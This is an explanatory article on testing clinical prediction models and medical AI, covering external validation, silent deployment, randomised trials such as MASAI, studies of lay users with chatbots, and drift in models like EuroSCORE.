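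Registration is routine for clinical trials but very rare for prediction models, as the orthopaedic abstracts show. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology*, a 2026 commentary, lists a preregistered analysis plan among the steps authors should take to make a model's performance reliable.

Registration is also easier to cheat on in this field. A trial team registers before the first patient joins, when there are no results. A team working with old hospital records may already have the outcomes, so it could run the analysis, see what works and then register that as its plan. A secure data platform could help by keeping a public log of every analysis, so readers could see how many the team ran before and after registering.

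### Language models that change after the study

Researchers who test a commercial language model usually can't store a copy of it, as they could with a model they built themselves, because it runs on the company's computers. Kapoor and colleagues warn that such models can give different answers to the same question and can change without adequate notice. The company can also withdraw a model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that many researchers had used in published work. After protests, it kept access open for researchers.

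*Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, a 2026 review, recommends that authors report the model's version, the date they used it, the prompts, and the settings that control word selection. These details identify the system that produced the result, but they don't restore access to a model that the company has retired.

Suppose a team gives a language model 500 discharge letters, some with a planted drug error, and the model finds 92% of the errors. Six months later the vendor replaces the model. If the team saved all 500 of the model's answers, another group can check whether the team graded them correctly. If the team also kept the letters, it can run them through the new version and see whether that version still finds 92% of the errors. A hospital that buys the product needs this second result because it will use the new version. The team should probably share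 the letters only under controlled access, because a later model might learn the answers from a public copy.

Researchers can rerun a study years later if they test a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and archive those weights. But the result applies only to that model, so a hospital that uses a commercial model would still need a separate test.

### Five questions for a first look

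PROBAST+AI takes time, especially because Moons and colleagues recommend a separate assessment for each model in a paper. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models*, propose five questions for a quicker first look at models in papers that medical journals have published or received. They are concerned that few models reach routine care, and attribute this partly to poor reporting, models that don't work well beyond the population they were developed in, and a lack of software that clinicians can easily use.

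The oncology review, *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, has its own short list for reviewers:

1. Is the study clearly reported?
2. Does its design have a low risk of bias?
3. Does the outcome it measures match the clinical claim?
4. Did the team test the model in conditions like those of real use?
5. Is there any evidence beyond an internal test on past data?

The hypothetical kidney study fails the last question in all three versions, including the one in which the researchers wrongly believed they had kept the test patients separate. Even without finding the faulty line of code, an editor could see that nobody had tested the model on patients from elsewhere.

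## How is a model tested on new patients, and what do the tests show?

Checklists and shared code can expose a flawed study, but researchers have to test a model on new patients to find out whether it works for them. They can use stored records from another hospital, run the model on current patients, or conduct a randomised trial. The stronger tests cost more and take longer, and many models never undergo them.

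| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Reporting guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Accuracy on past patients from another place or time | Whether the model copes with live data | TRIPOD+AI |
| Silent deployment | Accuracy and number of alerts on live data at one hospital | How staff would respond | TRIPOD+AI, for the accuracy results |
| Small-scale live use | Whether staff understand the output and act on it safely | Whether patients do better | DECIDE-AI |
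| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better in the trial's hospitals | Whether the benefit lasts, or occurs elsewhere | CONSORT-AI |
| Monitoring after launch | Whether the inputs, alerts or accuracy are changing | Whether the model caused a change in outcomes | None of these |

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers early studies in which a few staff use an AI system on real patients. It asks authors to report who the users were, how often they followed the advice and what went wrong. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds items to the standard reporting checklist for randomised trials. Authors have to state which version of the software they tested, how it got its data and how staff used its output. A badly designed study can comply with either guideline, as it can with TRIPOD+AI.

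Collins and colleagues warn that people may take "validated" to mean that a model is approved for clinical use. The term usually means only that somebody has run a test from the first row of the table, and the model may have done badly on it.

### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

An AUROC of 0.85 at an outside hospital describes how well the model performed on that hospital's patients in that period. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that even good results from dozens of places can't guarantee that a model will work in the next one.

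A model's performance can change at a new hospital partly because hospitals see different patients, even if they admit them by the same rules. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, the average age at the largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. Patients who are similar to one another are also harder to rank by risk. When researchers tested 104 models of cardiovascular disease on data from clinical trials, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. People in trials tend to resemble one another, and after adjustment for this the median was 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the mix of patients rather than a fault in the models.

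Hospitals also measure things differently. In another ovarian tumour study, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy varied from roughly 0% to 20% depending on which clinician asked. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More careful measurement can also make a model less accurate, because a model trained on unreliable readings of a variable learns to give that variable little weight, even at a hospital that measures it well.

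A model's performance can also depend on the equipment. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request. The network had learned very little about fractures that would be useful at a hospital with different scanners.

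Definitions of the outcome differ too. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues) reports that the AUROC of a sepsis model trained on American intensive care records fell from 0.84 to 0.67 when the model was run unchanged on 40,132 admissions in Berlin. The Sepsis-3 definition normally requires a laboratory culture as well as antibiotics, but the Berlin data had no culture results, so the team took at least three days of antibiotics as the sign of infection. This change may explain some of the drop, but the study can't show how much. The model also used the absence of a measurement as an input, and doctors in Berlin may order tests for different reasons than American doctors do.

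Even if none of this changes, the disease may be more common in one hospital than in another. Suppose two hospitals use a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and each runs it on 1,000 patients:

| | Hospital A, 2% ill | Hospital B, 7% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 20 | 70 |
| Ill patients flagged | 12 | 42 |
| Well patients flagged | 98 | 93 |
| PPV | 12/110, or 11% | 42/135, or 31% |

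Nurses at hospital A deal with eight false alarms for every true one, and nurses at hospital B with about two. Staff at A might reasonably decide that the alerts aren't worth the interruption, although the software performs equally well at both hospitals. In real hospitals, its performance can also differ, because a hospital with more sepsis will often have sicker patients without sepsis too, which lowers the specificity.

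Researchers tested the Wang model, which predicts death in hospital, on 24 groups of COVID-19 patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but in a new place it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87 (95% prediction interval). Calibration varied far more, and the number of deaths in a new place could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. A hospital that relied on the average result could therefore have expected about four times as many deaths as occurred, or about half as many.

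### A model that failed in new trials

A psychiatric study gives the clearest demonstration that a model can work on one group of patients and fail on a very similar one. Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others, and psychiatrists would like to know in advance which patients will benefit. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data on 1,513 patients from five antipsychotic trials with the same sponsor, the same symptom scale and similar records. A penalised regression model used 217 facts recorded about each patient at the start of treatment to predict who would be in remission four weeks later.

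They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing scores 0.5:

| Where the team tested the model | Average | Range | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to train it | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| On held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| On patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
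| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's abstract contrasts "high accuracy" within a trial with chance performance outside it, but the high accuracy is the 0.72 the models scored on the patients they were trained on. Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 appeared in cross-validation, before the models were tested on a second trial. Their predictions were only modestly better than chance for new patients from the same trial, and most of that advantage disappeared in other trials.

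Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the models' failures. The patients may have differed too much between trials, since 47% of people in their first episode of psychosis reached remission but only 24% of older adults did. The trials may not have recorded factors that affect the outcome, such as patients' social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on details of how each trial was run. No model can learn the effect of those details from a single trial, because they are the same for everyone in it. The first explanation can't fully explain the failures, because the models did little better between the most similar trials. A more flexible type of model failed in the same way.

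Two of the five trials were too small to be good tests. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. Only 24 patients in the trial of older adults and 58 in the trial of teenagers reached remission. A single poor result in either trial means little, but the average over 20 pairs of trials is hard to explain by chance.

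Chekroud, who co-founded a company that matches patients to mental health treatment, told Psychiatric News that such models are "good at predicting the past" (*Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*). He compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, which doctors don't get excited about because they know most of the drugs will fail later.

### A model that held up, and one that fell short

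Duke University has used a deep learning model called Sepsis Watch in routine care since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. The patients came from another state and the visits took place at least four years after those in the training data. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives these results:

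| | Akron City | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| PPV, if the threshold catches 60% of cases | 24% | 23% | 16% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, if the threshold gives a PPV of 20% | 76% | 71% | 27% | 61% |

The model's AUROC in Ohio was at least as high as the 0.88 from its original internal test. The variation between sites was small for AUROC but not for the alerts, although the paper describes it as small. Green had the highest AUROC, but its alerts performed worst. If staff there required one in five alerts to be correct, the model would miss nearly three-quarters of sepsis cases. This is probably because sepsis is rarer at Green, which is an emergency department without a hospital attached.

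These results call for caution, partly because most of the researchers worked at Duke, which developed the model. They used stored records and counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The preprint also has no analysis limited to scores from before doctors suspected sepsis, and that kind of analysis changed the verdict on Epic's first model. Predicting sepsis is also easier than predicting remission from schizophrenia. Pulse and temperature are among the model's inputs and are also part of the definition of sepsis, so these measurements can show a patient moving towards the criteria hours before meeting them. This relationship is likely to hold in any hospital.

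*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a commercial model at two emergency departments in a large children's health system and found it less accurate than the vendor had reported. The researchers used the threshold and alert timing that applied in practice. They concluded that a vendor's figures are hard to apply to another hospital because workflows, record-keeping habits and patients differ.

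Sepsis occurs in about three of every 1,000 visits to such departments, so even a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would have a PPV of just over 2%.

### Should every hospital run its own test?

If accuracy depends this much on where a model is used, a hospital may learn more from its own patients than from a study done elsewhere. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on local data before using it and repeat the test at intervals, which they call recurring local validation.

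Youssef and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose an external dataset because it is available, not because it resembles the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. They also question whether a model should work everywhere. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital operates, such as which tests doctors order and when. If a model predicted readmission equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how, given how different the patients and the care are. They note that Epic moved in the direction they recommend when it announced that it would tune its sepsis model to each hospital.

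One objection, which Valan and colleagues raise, is that many hospitals lack the expertise, staff and computing power to tune a model locally. Another is that a hospital may have too few cases. By the 100-to-200 rule, a hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year would need two to four years of data for one adequate test, and by then its patients or the software may have changed. An emergency department with 20,000 child visits a year would see about 60 cases of sepsis among them. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can help to adapt a model. That may be true, but a hospital still needs enough cases to test whether the adapted version works.

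If 500 hospitals each retrain a model on local data, they end up with different models, and a good result for one is weaker evidence about the others than if all the hospitals used the same model. Studies at several sites therefore have to test the retraining procedure as well as the model.

Van Calster and colleagues also recommend local validation, but as an addition to large studies in many places. This seems the better position, because a study of 20 hospitals shows how much a model's accuracy varies, and a small hospital can use that range to judge how bad its own result might be. It can't learn the range from its own 50 cases. Van Calster and colleagues also question journals' demands that every paper on a new model include an external validation, because researchers may pick the one outside dataset on which the model does well.

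### Silent deployment

A hospital can learn about a model quickly by running it on current patients without showing anyone the output. Youssef and colleagues suggest starting with the hospital's past records, then running the model this way, comparing its predictions with what happens to patients, and adjusting it before launch.

Silent deployment can expose faults that tests on stored records miss. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 2 pm and the laboratory reports the result at 3.10 pm, but the hospital's archive files the result under 2 pm. In a test on the archive, the model gets the result 70 minutes earlier than it would in real use. An alert that seemed to come an hour before the doctor noticed anything in the archive test would arrive in real use after the doctor had read the same result. The model can also fail because a ward records blood pressure in a field that the software doesn't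 read.

The number of alerts is the easiest thing to measure, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for cases of the disease. In the Sepsis Watch preprint, a threshold of 0.1 at the Akron City emergency department would catch almost every case and give an average of seven hours' warning, but it would send 147 alerts a day, about 47 for each true case. A threshold of 0.6 would catch 84% of cases with 29 alerts a day, of which one in five would be right. Elsewhere the preprint gives only seven alerts a day for that department, with the same share correct. That looks too low, since the department probably had five or six cases a day, and catching three-quarters of them would take about 20 alerts. Running the model silently for a few weeks would show the actual number. Valan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial in which clinicians check whether the flagged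 patients deserve attention.

Silent running also gives a hospital its last chance to measure a model's accuracy before the alerts can change what happens to patients and so distort the measurement. But because staff don't see the alerts during silent running, it can't show whether they would act on them or whether doing so would help patients.

### Do patients do better?

Kshatri (2026), an emergency physician in India, argues in *From AUC to Action* that tests of a sepsis alert should check whether patients get the right antibiotics sooner, whether staff can handle the alerts, and whether patients who don't need treatment avoid it. He doesn't think a higher AUROC should be the goal.

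The easiest way to test whether a model helps patients is to compare outcomes before and after launch. The children's sepsis study did this, with 741 cases before the alerts began and 1,114 after. Children got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics 10 minutes sooner, although the difference for antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance. The share who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, which was not statistically significant. By a simple calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.7. Staff also diagnosed sepsis in a larger share of visits after launch, so deaths may have fallen partly because the later group included more mild cases. The same may be true of the before-and-after study of Epic's model.

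Researchers can also compare patients whose clinicians responded to an alert quickly with those whose clinicians didn't. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly. They may have been slower with patients whose illness was confusing, and those patients may have been more likely to die in any case.

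Kshatri cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. Pooling studies makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. All of these results could be accurate and still be due to hospitals paying more attention to sepsis, rather than to the alerts.

Random assignment deals with this problem, and the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden used it on a large scale. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram there. According to Lund University, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two of them would read it. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

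Those results left open whether the AI-supported readings missed dangerous cancers. The final results, from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, address this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women:

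| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial shows that AI-supported screening saves a great deal of work and is not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

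The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. The published figures imply that AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers than standard screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the other additional cancers would have appeared later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment, but other women might have had treatment they didn't need. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ cancers, which are more likely to be harmless. The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer.

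The result depends on how many radiologists read each mammogram, as well as on the software. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each one, so there would be no second reading to eliminate.

### Accurate chatbots that did not help

An accurate model can still fail to help the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read doctors' descriptions of medical problems that someone might have at home. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most people meant an internet search or their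 own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a language model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people without a chatbot did better at naming conditions. Their odds of getting one right were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the people without one did. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and all of them tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

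When the models worked alone, they had the doctors' full description. In conversation, they had only what the user typed, and they mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases. When the researchers read 30 conversations closely, they found that 16 began with an incomplete account of the symptoms, and the user added more later in only seven of those. Users then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Users' final answers included conditions that were right 39% of the time, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

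The models also produced errors. Two users sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. A model's advice to one user was to seek emergency care, and its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also gave the models a standard test, 236 MedQA exam questions on the same medical conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Memorised exam questions can't explain the gap, because the models also did well on the new scenarios when they worked alone. The team then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted how real people did.

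The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The three models are also old now. A newer model might ask better questions and so bring out symptoms that users left out, but users would still have to recognise good advice and follow it.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an accurate model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In another, physicians with a language model diagnosed patients only slightly better than physicians without one, and the model alone did better than both groups. The Hypotension Prediction Index had a high AUROC, but its largest trial found no clear benefit to patients' kidneys.

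A more recent trial had a better result. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google, with general cardiologists. Assessments that cardiologists made with AMIE's help had fewer errors overall, and reviewers preferred them. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually caught these errors and often described them as mild. In one case, AMIE reported a feature on a heart scan that the scan report didn't mention. AMIE would correct itself when a cardiologist asked about the error.

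This suggests the gap between a model's score and its users' results is smaller when the users are experts. A cardiologist knows which details to give the model and can tell when it has invented a finding. Errors at the same 6.5% rate could do much more harm to a patient at home, who would have no reason to ask the question that prompts a correction. The trial did not test AMIE without a doctor, and its researchers consider such use premature.

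### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes every test can still become inaccurate, because patients and treatments change. EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is a well-documented example. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of its predictions for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
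|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |

EuroSCORE's predicted deaths rose because patients were getting older and had more risk factors, while actual deaths fell because surgery and anaesthesia were improving. By the end, the formula predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred. A hospital with ordinary results would have looked outstanding if judged against those predictions, and some patients might have turned down an operation because their risk was overstated.

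The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the drift. The same happened with models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, which were built on patients from 2003. By 2012 they overestimated the risk, although their AUROC had stayed at around 0.75. Such drift is fairly easy to correct, because the ranking of patients is still sound and analysts may only need to rescale the risks.

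A model that changes treatment is much harder to monitor. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, a report on the first use of Sepsis Watch at Duke, describes the problem as a feedback loop. Suppose the model flags a patient with a fever and falling blood pressure, a doctor gives antibiotics at once, and the patient never develops sepsis. The record shows a high score and no sepsis, which counts as a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the model on such records, the model will learn that patients like this one are at low risk, and it may stop flagging them.

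A hospital can avoid this by withholding the alerts for a small, randomly chosen group of patients and comparing them with the rest. That would measure both the model's accuracy and its benefit, and the hospital could repeat the comparison every year. But if the alerts save lives, some patients in the group without them will die as a result. The case for withholding alerts is therefore strongest at launch, when nobody knows whether they help, and weakens as evidence of benefit builds.
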